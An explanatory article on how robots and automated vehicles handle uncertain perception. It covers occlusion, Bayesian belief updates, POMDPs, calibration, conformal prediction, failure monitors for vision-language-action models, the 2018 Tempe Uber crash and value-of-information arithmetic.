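# How robots and self-driving vehicles should act when their perception is uncertain

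## The situation and the four possible responses

Robots and self-driving vehicles act on data from cameras, lasers and other sensors that often fit more than one state of the world. When the possible states call for different actions, the machine faces *perceptual uncertainty*. For example, a delivery robot may be unable to tell whether a puddle is two centimetres deep, which it can cross, or twenty, which it can't. It usually doesn't need to know whether a wall is white or cream. The four broad responses to perceptual uncertainty are to proceed, perhaps more slowly; to look, by moving or waiting to sense more; to ask a human; and to stop.

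A small driverless delivery car is travelling at 30 km/h along a residential street. A van at the kerb ahead hides the mouth of a footpath just beyond it, between two gardens. Probably nobody is there, but a child may be about to run out.

The car loses nothing by proceeding if the footpath is empty, but it may not have room to brake if the child is there. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance but does little to show what is behind the van. To look, the car can edge towards the middle of the road, where it can see past the van sooner but also meets oncoming traffic. Or it can wait for somebody to come out, but if the footpath is empty, it will wait forever. A remote operator sees only the images from the car's cameras, and the van blocks most of that view. If the car stops, the drivers behind will start pulling out around it, past the same footpath, and it will eventually have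 to set off again with the gap still unseen.

Indoor robots face the same choice at lower speed. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) describe a robot told to collect all the mugs in a room. It can see two on a table, but a vase blocks part of its view and a cupboard is closed. It could go round the table, open the cupboard, ask the user whether there are more mugs, or pick up the two it has found. It misses mugs if it acts too soon and wastes time on things it already knows if it explores too long. Their design, which they have yet to build and test, treats all four options as competing actions in one control loop.

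### Where the uncertainty comes from

The van is a case of *occlusion*, in which an object blocks the sensor's view of part of the scene. Most sensors cannot see through opaque objects. A driving policy cannot assume the worst about every hidden space, because avoiding every road user who might be there may be impossible, as *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) points out, or may make the car so cautious that it makes little progress.

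Rain, dirt or a partial hardware fault can also degrade a camera, a radar or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) supplies driving data with such degradation added in controlled amounts so that engineers can test for it. Degradation and occlusion make each other worse. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated run in which a parked ambulance partly blocked the view during heavy rain, and judges the situation unsafe because the perception system detected objects too late and with too little confidence.

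A robot may also sense something clearly enough but be unable to tell which of two familiar descriptions fits it. A cup in shadow may be clean or dirty. In an office building, a T-junction can look like an L-junction to a robot coming down the corridor.

Unfamiliar objects are a different case because no familiar description fits them. The perception model tested in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) drew boxes around a trash can and a vending machine but could not label them reliably. Such a system uses a confidence threshold to determine which objects to treat as possibly unknown. Raising the threshold catches more unknown objects but also causes more false alarms about ordinary ones. At the threshold chosen in the paper, the model detected 83 percent of the known objects and 71 percent of the unknown ones.

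Finally, everything may be in plain view and correctly labelled, but its meaning may still be unclear. For example, a police officer may be standing in a junction with one arm raised. The car's software detects the officer, the raised arm and the green light, but these don't show whether the officer is signalling to the car or to an oncoming lorry.

### What more sensing can settle

Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise and chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For driving, *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share sensor data, classes sensor noise, variable surroundings and measurement error as aleatoric, and limited or patchy training data as epistemic. As a rule, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

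That rule is misleading for the car behind the van. Suppose engineers collect a million pictures taken from the car's present position, each with a record of whether somebody then walked out. A model trained on them can learn only how often that happens, so under the rule the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric and irreducible. Yet the car can reduce it by driving forward a few metres to see past the van. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes of data overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added, and concludes that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is an absolute notion. *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible kind.

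In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how one is allowed to collect the next observation. In the paper's example, a hidden coin has already landed, and readings can be taken at two places. Readings at place 0 are random and unrelated to the coin, while a reading at place 1 shows the coin exactly. The task is to predict the reading at place 1 using training data only from place 0. No number of readings from place 0 makes the prediction better than a guess, but a single reading from place 1 settles it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three categories instead of the textbooks' two: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and uncertainty that only data from a different source removes. The theorem concerns training data, but it carries over naturally to a robot deciding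 where to point its camera.

More observation helps the car at the kerb only if something it can observe would differ between the possible situations. With occlusion, there usually is such an observation, if the car can get to the viewpoint safely. Random sensor noise averages out over repeated frames, but mud on the lens stays in every frame, so the car needs a wiper or another sensor. A second angle often settles what an ambiguous object is, and a robot arm can pick the object up. Unfamiliar objects are harder, because a sharper picture of a vending machine doesn't give the model a category it lacks. Engineers can add vending machines to the training set for future cars, but the car at the kerb may only need to establish that the object is solid and not moving. A sharper image is also unlikely to clarify what the police officer means, though the officer's next gesture might, as might a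 human who knows such gestures.

### Belief, and how an observation changes it

A *belief* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has sensed. Bayes' rule describes how the belief should change after a new observation.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one van in ten has somebody behind it, and the car has a detector that looks for feet in the gap under the van. The detector fires eight times in ten when somebody is there and one time in ten when nobody is. Out of 100 vans, it fires at 8 of the 10 with a person behind them and 9 of the 90 without. Since 8 of those 17 alarms are real, an alarm raises the belief that somebody is there from 0.10 to 8/17, or about 0.47. Even after a fairly good detector fires, it is still slightly more likely that nobody is there. If the detector stays silent, the belief drops to 2/83, or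 about 0.02.

If the detector fires again, the same arithmetic gives 0.88, but only if its errors on the two occasions are independent. If a plastic bag caught under the van set it off the first time, the bag will set it off again, and the second alarm adds almost no evidence. A camera delivers many frames a second, and software that counted each frame as fresh evidence would raise the probability from 0.10 to above 0.999 after five frames of the same bag.

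The agent's own movements change the belief too. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a small example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability. When it tries to go east it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and a wall at either end keeps it where it is. It tries east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It tries east again, still sees no goal, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has seen nothing distinctive at any point and has a fair idea of where it is. In symbols, the new belief $b'$ in a state $s'$, after action $a$ and observation $o$, is

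$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability of being in $s'$ after the movement but before the observation, calculated from the old belief $b$ and the probability $T$ of getting from each state $s$ to $s'$. The factor $O$ is the probability of making this observation in $s'$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

### The decision as a POMDP

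A belief does not say what to do. The standard model that connects the two is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which an agent acts in steps without fully seeing the state it is in. Its parts are easy to name for the delivery car:

- The *states* are the ways the world might be: somebody behind the van or nobody, and the car at this position and speed.
- The *actions* are what the car can do, including edging out, calling a human and braking.
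- The *observations* are what its sensors may return, such as an alarm from the detector or silence.
- The *transition probabilities* ($T$ above) give the chance that each action leads from one state to another.
- The *observation probabilities* ($O$ above) give the chance of each sensor reading in each state.
- The *rewards* put a number on every action in every state, heavily negative for a collision and slightly negative for a delay.

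A solution is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

The model treats gathering information as part of acting, because every action changes the world a little and also reveals something about it. Asking a question takes time, as Kaelbling and colleagues observe, and a robot can learn that it is in a dead end by driving forward and crashing. They compare choosing an action to a more complicated calculation of the *value of information* (the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it). The four responses can therefore be compared on one scale, and looking can be the best choice even for an agent in a hurry. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, mention a car at a junction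 without signals that slows down to find out what the other drivers intend to do and gets across sooner as a result.

Acting on the most likely state is not good enough, as a standard example used by Lauri and colleagues shows. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. It gains 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. After listening once, the agent is 85 percent sure where the treasure is, but opening that door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, the agent is about 97 percent sure, and the expected value of opening the door rises to about +6.7. The certainty needed before acting depends on how much is at stake, so it would be far higher if a mistake could harm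 a child.

Solving a POMDP exactly is mostly impractical in a car. Lauri and colleagues put the limit for exact advance solutions at a few dozen states. In the worst case, describing the best policy for the tiger problem takes 3 pieces for one step, 27 for two steps and 2,187 for three, before any pruning, so real systems approximate. A POMDP also needs probabilities. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) deals with the common case in which nobody supplies them and the agent has to learn them from experience. A designer who has no good figure for how often children stand behind vans will not get one from the formalism. Still, writing the problem as a POMDP forces the designer to specify how much worse a collision is than a delay, which an informal rule like "stop if unsure" leaves out.

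### What Level 4 demands when nobody can take over

Older or simpler systems have a fifth option, which is to hand control to a driver. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of driving automation, defines an *automated driving system* (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

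At Level 3 the ADS does all of this, but a person must be ready to take over on request, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, and the ADS must also perform the fallback within its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions it was designed for. It must bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, when a relevant system fails, the car is about to leave its domain, or a user requests it. It may still get *remote assistance*, meaning advice from a distant human while the vehicle controls steering and braking, but it cannot rely on anyone to drive.

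None of those three triggers fits the delivery car. Nothing has failed, it is on a street it was designed for, and nobody has asked it to stop. Under SAE's definitions, dealing with the hidden footpath is part of ordinary driving, and the ADS has to cope with it as a driver would. When sensors do fail, the uncertainty can make the fallback harder too. In a hypothetical case from a Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary (2022), a car hits a deer, loses critical sensors and can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the traffic lane may then be the best the ADS can do. According to the commentary, this should still be called a failure of the ADS, because the road and the rest of the car would have allowed a better outcome.

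J3016 describes and classifies driving automation and is not law, but binding rules are coming. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. A draft regulation on approving vehicles with these systems is now before the member countries, which have six months from notification to object (United Nations, 2026).

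### Reversibility, time and other people

Two machines with the same belief can be right to act differently, partly because some actions cannot be undone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, compare agents that operate computers with agents that operate robots. A program that clicks the wrong button can often return to an earlier state, though not always, since some transactions are final. A robot that knocks over a glass has to continue from broken glass and a wet floor, and has lost some of its earlier options. They conclude that a robot should consider reversibility when planning, before it commits to an action, as well as when recovering afterwards. There is therefore a case for responding to uncertainty with the action that keeps the most other actions available. Creeping forward half a metre is a good way for a car to see more if it can stop again at once,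 but a poor one if it puts the front of the car in a cycle lane. Stopping is easy to undo on a quiet street but may not be on a level crossing.

At 30 km/h the car covers about 8 metres a second, so it would travel more than 80 metres while a human took ten seconds to answer a question. It must slow down or stop before it can ask, so asking also carries the risks of stopping. A robot standing at a kitchen table can wait for an answer with almost no downside. Observations also become outdated. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers nearly three metres in two seconds, so a pavement that was empty two seconds ago could now have somebody on it.

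People make the largest difference. They can be hurt, and they bear consequences that the machine's operator does not. A stopped robot in an empty warehouse aisle delays one parcel, but a stopped car in a narrow street may delay an ambulance. People also react to what the machine does. A pedestrian may take the car's slowing down as an invitation to cross, and the driver behind may take it as a reason to overtake, so a manoeuvre meant to make the scene clearer can change it. Sometimes that helps, as when the pedestrian waves the car on. The time of day matters too, because it affects how likely people are to be nearby. At three in the morning, the delivery car might reasonably pass the van at a reduced speed. At the end of the school day, with the same van and a detector that again reports nothing, the car starts from a higher probability that somebody is there, and it should be slow enough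 to stop before it reaches the gap.

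## Detecting that perception has not settled the question

The car watching for feet under the van had a detector with known error rates. In practice, a robot or car usually gets its probabilities from a neural network, and those probabilities may be inaccurate. Suppose the delivery car's network assigns the lane ahead a confidence of 0.65 for "clear", 0.30 for "blocked" and 0.05 for "other". Whether the car should treat the lane as clear depends partly on how often a score like 0.65 is right.

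### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the lanes it labels clear with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 percent should be clear. Ordinary training does not enforce this, as Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a network makes a hundred predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

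Engineers can shrink the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy by rescaling its raw outputs with one or two numbers fitted to held-out cases (*temperature scaling* is the best-known version). But this leaves the scores in the same order. If the network scored a closed lane as more likely to be clear than an open one, it still will after rescaling.

A well-calibrated score can also be useless for judging an individual case. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of predicting whether a simulated robot arm would complete its task. The arm ran on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. One method gave every run the same prediction, the average success rate. It had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.017, but could not tell failing runs from successful ones. Its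 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.5, the same as guessing. The paper's own monitor had a calibration error of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.876. It also had a better *Brier score*, 0.068 against 0.094 for the constant prediction. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and it penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between runs.

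### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a network's scores into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, and it doesn't require the scores to be calibrated. The common "split" version keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. For a rate of 90 percent, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 cases with known answers that the network did not see in training.
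2. For each case, calculate a *nonconformity score*: one minus the confidence that the network gave to the true answer. A high score means that the network gave the truth little weight.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.72.
4. For a new case, put every answer with a nonconformity score of at most 0.72 into the set. That means every answer with a confidence of at least 0.28.

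In the delivery car's case, the set includes "clear" (0.65) and "blocked" (0.30) but not "other" (0.05). The two answers in the set call for different actions, so the question is still open, even though the network's score for "clear" is more than twice as high as its score for "blocked". If the scores were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the set would include only "clear". KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, asks a human when its set includes more than one option.

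The 90 percent comes from counting. The true answer to the new case also has a nonconformity score, which nobody knows yet. Put it together with the 99 known scores and sort all 100. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). It has a 90 percent chance of being in the first 90, and then it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the true answer is in the set. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

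$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, use the same rule to bound how far a robot's proposed movement is from an expert's. When $k$ is larger than $n$, they set the threshold to infinity, so the bound excludes nothing. A 90 percent rate therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases to be of any use, and a 99.9 percent rate needs at least 999.

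The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 10 of every 100 scenes contain roadworks. Sets that contain the correct answer in all of the other 90 scenes and none of those 10 still meet the 90 percent target. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. A poor network can meet the target by including several possible answers in nearly every set, so a car that relied on it would rarely get a definite answer at a junction.

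The argument depends on *exchangeability*, meaning the 100 cases were equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this. The assumption fails if engineers collect the calibration cases in summer and the car drives in snow, or if the car gets a new camera. It also fails for 99 consecutive frames from one drive, which resemble each other far more than they resemble a frame from tomorrow. A change in how the car drives can also violate it, because a car that stops further back from parked vans will record different images. Engineers therefore need to test the promised rate under the conditions in which the car will drive.

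### Monitoring a robot whose output is a movement

A VLA outputs movements, so there may be no list of answers to choose between. A monitor can instead check whether the robot is about to fail. It gives the run a failure score at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Failures are common. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80 to 90 percent on tasks that VLAs trained on and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

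The score that takes the least computation uses the VLA's own probabilities. Some VLAs build each movement from discrete units called tokens and assign a probability to each token. When Gu and colleagues used these probabilities directly to detect failures on new tasks in simulation, the average AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the formula. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give one reason that these probabilities can be a poor guide to failure. While an arm is moving with nothing in its grip, it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed. A VLA that learned from people who opened and closed it at random will give similar probabilities to both, which registers as high uncertainty even though the VLA does the task perfectly.

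They therefore trained a small network to predict a run's outcome from its sequence of token probabilities, using a record of which runs succeeded. They used *temporal-difference* learning, which pulls each prediction towards the one at the next step and only the last prediction towards the actual outcome. On new simulated tasks with a VLA called OpenVLA, AUROC rose from 0.56 for the best direct formula to 0.73. Comparing the prediction at every step with the final outcome reached 0.72, so nearly all of the gain came from training on outcomes at all. With another VLA, UniVLA, temporal-difference learning mattered much more, raising AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70. When they applied it to one of the *SAFE* monitors on OpenVLA, the Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but the monitor became worse at ranking runs, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.65.

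#### Disagreement

Many newer VLAs produce continuous movements and have no token probabilities. A monitor can instead run the VLA several times on the same image and measure how much the proposed movements differ. If only the random noise from which the model generates each movement changes between runs, the differences include harmless variety, such as two equally good ways to reach a cup. Comparing several separately trained models gives more information about gaps in training, but training and running several large VLAs takes a lot of computation.

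Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a substitute that needs less computation. They make four copies of the VLA, add small random changes to some of the weights in each, and give all five models the same starting noise. The copies should propose nearly the same movement if training has taught the model what to do in a situation, and more varied movements if it hasn't. Across 12 sets of simulated tasks with altered objects, positions or surroundings, this method had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.814 for varying the noise, and it did better on every set. Varying the noise did tend to flag failures sooner, on average about halfway through a failed run.

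#### Unfamiliar input

A monitor can also learn what successful runs look like and flag anything else. Nobody then has to collect failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested nine failure scores learned this way in a framework called FAIL-Detect. The best one uses a network trained to convert observations from successful runs into something close to standard random noise. An unfamiliar observation comes out far from the centre of the noise, and its squared distance from the centre is the failure score.

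The reported *balanced accuracy* was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robot arms. This measure averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent. Both figures use whichever score worked best on each task, so a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Robots often succeed despite unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues had a robot wipe up a spill with a green towel after training it only on white and grey ones. They also had it fold a crumpled towel next to a spatula it had never seen. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the scores they tried raised too many false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Setting the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires the robot to have already worked in those conditions.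 In Lee and Har's tests, one popular unfamiliarity score had an AUROC of 0.97 on one set of altered tasks and 0.54 on another. But on their real arm, tested on a single task with an unfamiliar black cup, the same score reached 0.95, compared with 0.86 for their own method.

#### The policy's internal features

Gu and colleagues plotted the activations of the VLA's final layer during successful and failed runs and found that failures from different tasks ended up in the same region. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, its activations moved into that region. *SAFE* trains a network of one or two layers to recognise this, using only a label for each whole run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. On new simulated tasks, its better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best of the other methods. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the same version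 on recordings that Gu and colleagues had made with a real arm and got only 0.64 on new tasks.

VLAConf also reads internal features but learns mainly from successes. It assigns a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment in the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the string from the features. The network also takes the step number as an input, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a problem after the lift. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its string exactly. If it occurs $n$ times with different strings, the network's best prediction is their average, whose squared entries average about $1/n$. An output with large entries therefore indicates a rare situation. A rescaling with two parameters, fitted to a small set of successes and failures, turns this rarity score into a probability of success.

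Huang and colleagues then used this probability to decide when an expert program should briefly take over. When the expert helped in the riskiest 10 percent of 300 simulated runs, the success rate rose from 88.7 to 94.7 percent. When it helped in a random 9 percent, the rate rose to 89.7 percent. They picked the riskiest runs after watching each run to the end, which a robot in use cannot do, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

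#### Setting the alarm, and deciding before moving

Several of these monitors use conformal prediction to set the threshold, but here it limits only false alarms. Lee and Har took 50 successful runs under ordinary conditions, recorded the highest failure score in each, and used the 49th smallest as the threshold. A new successful run under those conditions then has at most a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm. The calculation used no failed runs, so it puts no limit on missed failures. If failed runs score no higher than successful ones, the monitor will miss about 95 percent of them, even though the limit on false alarms still holds.

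*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a system that decides before the robot moves whether to act, think further or refuse. It measures how far the first image and the instruction, taken together, are from examples the VLA has handled. It starts familiar tasks and refuses very unfamiliar ones. For tasks in between, the VLA's language part describes the scene and suggests subgoals. The system adds these to the instruction and scores the task once more, and it refuses if the result is still doubtful.

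On held-out examples, the three-way choice had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 87.5 percent. Over 1,440 simulated runs with two VLAs, the system refused 682 times, and 641 of those runs would have failed. On a real arm, 34 of 40 refusals prevented failures. The success rate didn't drop in any simulated condition, but the system decides only once and would not detect a person reaching into the scene a second later. The "think" step also uses the same image, so it may clarify an instruction but can't reveal a mug behind a vase.

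The monitors also differ in the data they need and the delay they add:

| Monitor | Needs failed runs? | Extra work for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Yes | Under 1 millisecond per step |
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | No | About 0.04 seconds per step |
| Perturbed copies (Lee and Har) | No | Four more runs of the model per step |
| VLAConf (Huang and colleagues) | A small set, for the final rescaling | A small network on features already computed |
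| Temporal-difference calibration (Francis-Meretzki and colleagues) | Yes | A small network |
| Act, Think or Abstain (Izzo and colleagues) | Yes | 0.5 seconds before the first movement, or 1.6 with "think" |

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A system can have plenty of evidence that it is unsure and make no use of it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, examined the system's data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

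| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Not moving after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the SUV's path |

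The system normally predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the positions from before the change. A newly labelled vehicle or bicycle therefore had no history. The system treated it as stationary until it had a history again, then predicted that it would follow its lane. It predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and for more than four seconds the system never predicted that she would enter the SUV's lane.

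According to the NTSB's final report, the system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second at that point, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system was designed not to brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't avoid, and it relied on the human operator to step in. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

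The SUV still had time to stop when the label changed to "bicycle". It was about 50 metres away, and stopping from 45 mph within the system's own braking limits takes a little over 40 metres. A car, a bicycle and an unknown object all call for braking if they are moving into the lane, so the uncertainty about the label would hardly have mattered if the system had kept track of the object's movement. The alternating labels were also a warning, a form of disagreement that took no extra computation to obtain. Uber later changed the software to take the tracking history into account. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

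### Confident errors

In Tempe the labels kept changing, but a network can also be wrong while giving the same label in every frame. Suppose a row of cones closes the lane, but the delivery car's network doesn't recognise the construction zone and keeps giving "clear" a confidence of 0.97. The conformal set then contains only "clear". This doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows the set to be wrong in 10 percent of cases. Engineers could lower the confidence threshold enough to include an answer with a confidence of 0.01, but then the set would contain more than one answer for almost every question on every street.

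Other signals can fail in the same way. Lee and Har cite evidence that VLAs sometimes ignore the instruction and repeat a memorised movement. If an arm has learned to reach for where the bowl used to be, slightly altered copies of the model may well all reach there too, and their agreement will look like certainty. In one set of tests that moved the objects, the arm succeeded only 21 percent of the time. AUROC was 0.48 for varying the noise and 0.37 for one of the unfamiliarity scores, on which failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. Comparing altered copies of the model did best, with 0.64. Huang and colleagues also found signs of a few very confident failures when they changed the lighting or the wording of the instruction, though most of those runs succeeded.

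A monitor cannot distinguish between two situations that give it the same input. If the camera network produces the same features for a closed lane as for an open one, every score calculated from those features will also be the same, and no threshold can separate the two. The monitor needs information from another source, such as another sensor or a closer view. For example, a lidar that detects the cones closing the lane as solid objects is enough to stop the car, however the camera network classifies them.

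## Choosing between the responses by the value of information

When perception leaves a question open, looking further takes time and asking someone takes their attention, so each is worthwhile only if it improves the machine's decision enough to justify that time or attention. Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, set out how to make that comparison in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He used the example of a construction company that is preparing a sealed bid and would pay to learn the lowest competing bid. The most it should pay is the profit it can expect with that knowledge minus the profit it can expect without it.

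For a robot it is easier to count costs. Take the expected cost of the best action now and subtract the expected cost of the best action after learning. The difference is the value of information, and the robot should look or ask only if this exceeds the price of doing so. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}\,[c(a,s)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[c(a,s)\mid o]\Big]$$

where $c(a,s)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $o$ is the observation. In the first term the robot has to choose one action for all the states it might be in. In the second it chooses after seeing $o$. The outer average is there because the robot must decide whether to look before it knows what it will see.

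*Perfect information* reveals the true state exactly. No sensor provides it, but its value is an upper limit on the value of any look or question. *Sample information* is what real sensors and people provide, an observation that may contain errors. Before subtracting the resources used to obtain it, neither kind can have negative value, because the robot could always ignore what it learned. This holds only if the robot has the right error rates, since a robot that trusts a bad sensor too much can end up worse off after looking.

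### A worked example

A delivery robot is at the edge of a puddle, and there is a 0.05 chance of a hole under the water. Driving into the hole would cost 1,000 in repairs, while stopping would cost 20 because somebody would have to come and collect the parcel. The numbers are invented, and all the costs fall on the company that owns the robot.

Proceeding costs 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average and stopping always costs 20, so without more information the robot should stop. With perfect information it would stop only at the one puddle in twenty that has a hole, at an average cost of 0.05 × 20 = 1. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 1 = 19.

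The robot can look by driving round to the far side of the puddle, which costs 2 in time and battery. From there it detects 90 percent of holes and gets a false alarm at 10 percent of harmless puddles. Out of 1,000 puddles, 50 have holes. The robot detects 45 of them and gets 95 false alarms, so it stops 140 times at a cost of 2,800. It also drives into the 5 holes it missed, at a cost of 5,000. The total is 7,800, or 7.8 per puddle. Without looking, the robot would do best to stop at every puddle, at a cost of 20 each, so the look is worth 20 − 7.8 = 12.2. Including the cost of the look, the total is 9.8 per puddle.

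The robot can also send pictures to a human, who spots 98 percent of holes and wrongly warns about 2 percent of harmless puddles. Out of 1,000 puddles, the human correctly warns about 49, wrongly warns about 19, and misses 1 hole. The resulting 68 stops and one accident cost 2,360, or 2.36 per puddle. Waiting for the answer adds 3 per puddle, which brings the total to 5.36, so the robot should ask the human.

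| Response | Driving into holes | Stopping | Price of looking or asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Stop | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Look | 5 | 2.8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Ask | 1 | 1.36 | 3 | 5.36 |
| Ask, with a longer delay | 1 | 1.36 | 12 | 14.36 |
| Ask a human who spots only 80 percent of holes | 10 | 1.18 | 3 | 14.18 |

The last two rows change one number each, and in both cases looking becomes the better choice. The loss from delay might be 12 if several robots are queuing for the same operator, and looking is better whenever that loss is above about 7.4. With the loss from delay back at 3, looking is better if the human spots fewer than about 89 percent of holes. A company deciding whether its robots should ask therefore needs to know how often its operators miss things and how fast they answer.

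Now suppose that the street is newly resurfaced and the chance of a hole is only 0.0005. The expected loss from proceeding is then 0.5. A look would still set off an alarm at about one puddle in ten, but fewer than one in 200 of those alarms would be real. Even after an alarm, the expected loss would be about 4.5 from proceeding and 20 from stopping. The robot would drive on whatever it saw, so the look is worth nothing. A warning from the human, who gives fewer false alarms, would be just enough to justify stopping. But that warning is so unlikely that the human's answer would reduce the expected loss by only 0.08, and asking adds 3.

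These figures are easy to calculate but hard to check on a working robot, because a log records what happened after the robot looked, not what would have happened if it hadn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that measuring the value of information requires paired trials, replays that branch where the robot decides whether to look, or a validated simulator.

### Action thresholds

The results at the puddle all depend on whether the chance of a hole is above or below 0.02. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991), derive the general formula, with medical diagnosis as their main application. An action such as stopping is worth taking if the probability of the hazard is above

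$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B}$$

where $C$ is what the action costs when there is no hazard and $B$ is what it saves when there is one. Stopping at a harmless puddle costs 20. Stopping at a hole saves 1,000 − 20 = 980. The threshold is therefore 20/1,000, or 0.02. If driving into the hole cost 100,000, it would be 0.0002.

An observation has value only if some possible result would move the belief across the threshold. At the first puddle, the robot's belief starts at 0.05. An alarm would raise it to 0.32, and a clear result would lower it to 0.006, which would change the action from stopping to proceeding. On the resurfaced street, even an alarm would raise the belief only from 0.0005 to about 0.0045, which is still below the threshold, so the observation has no value there.

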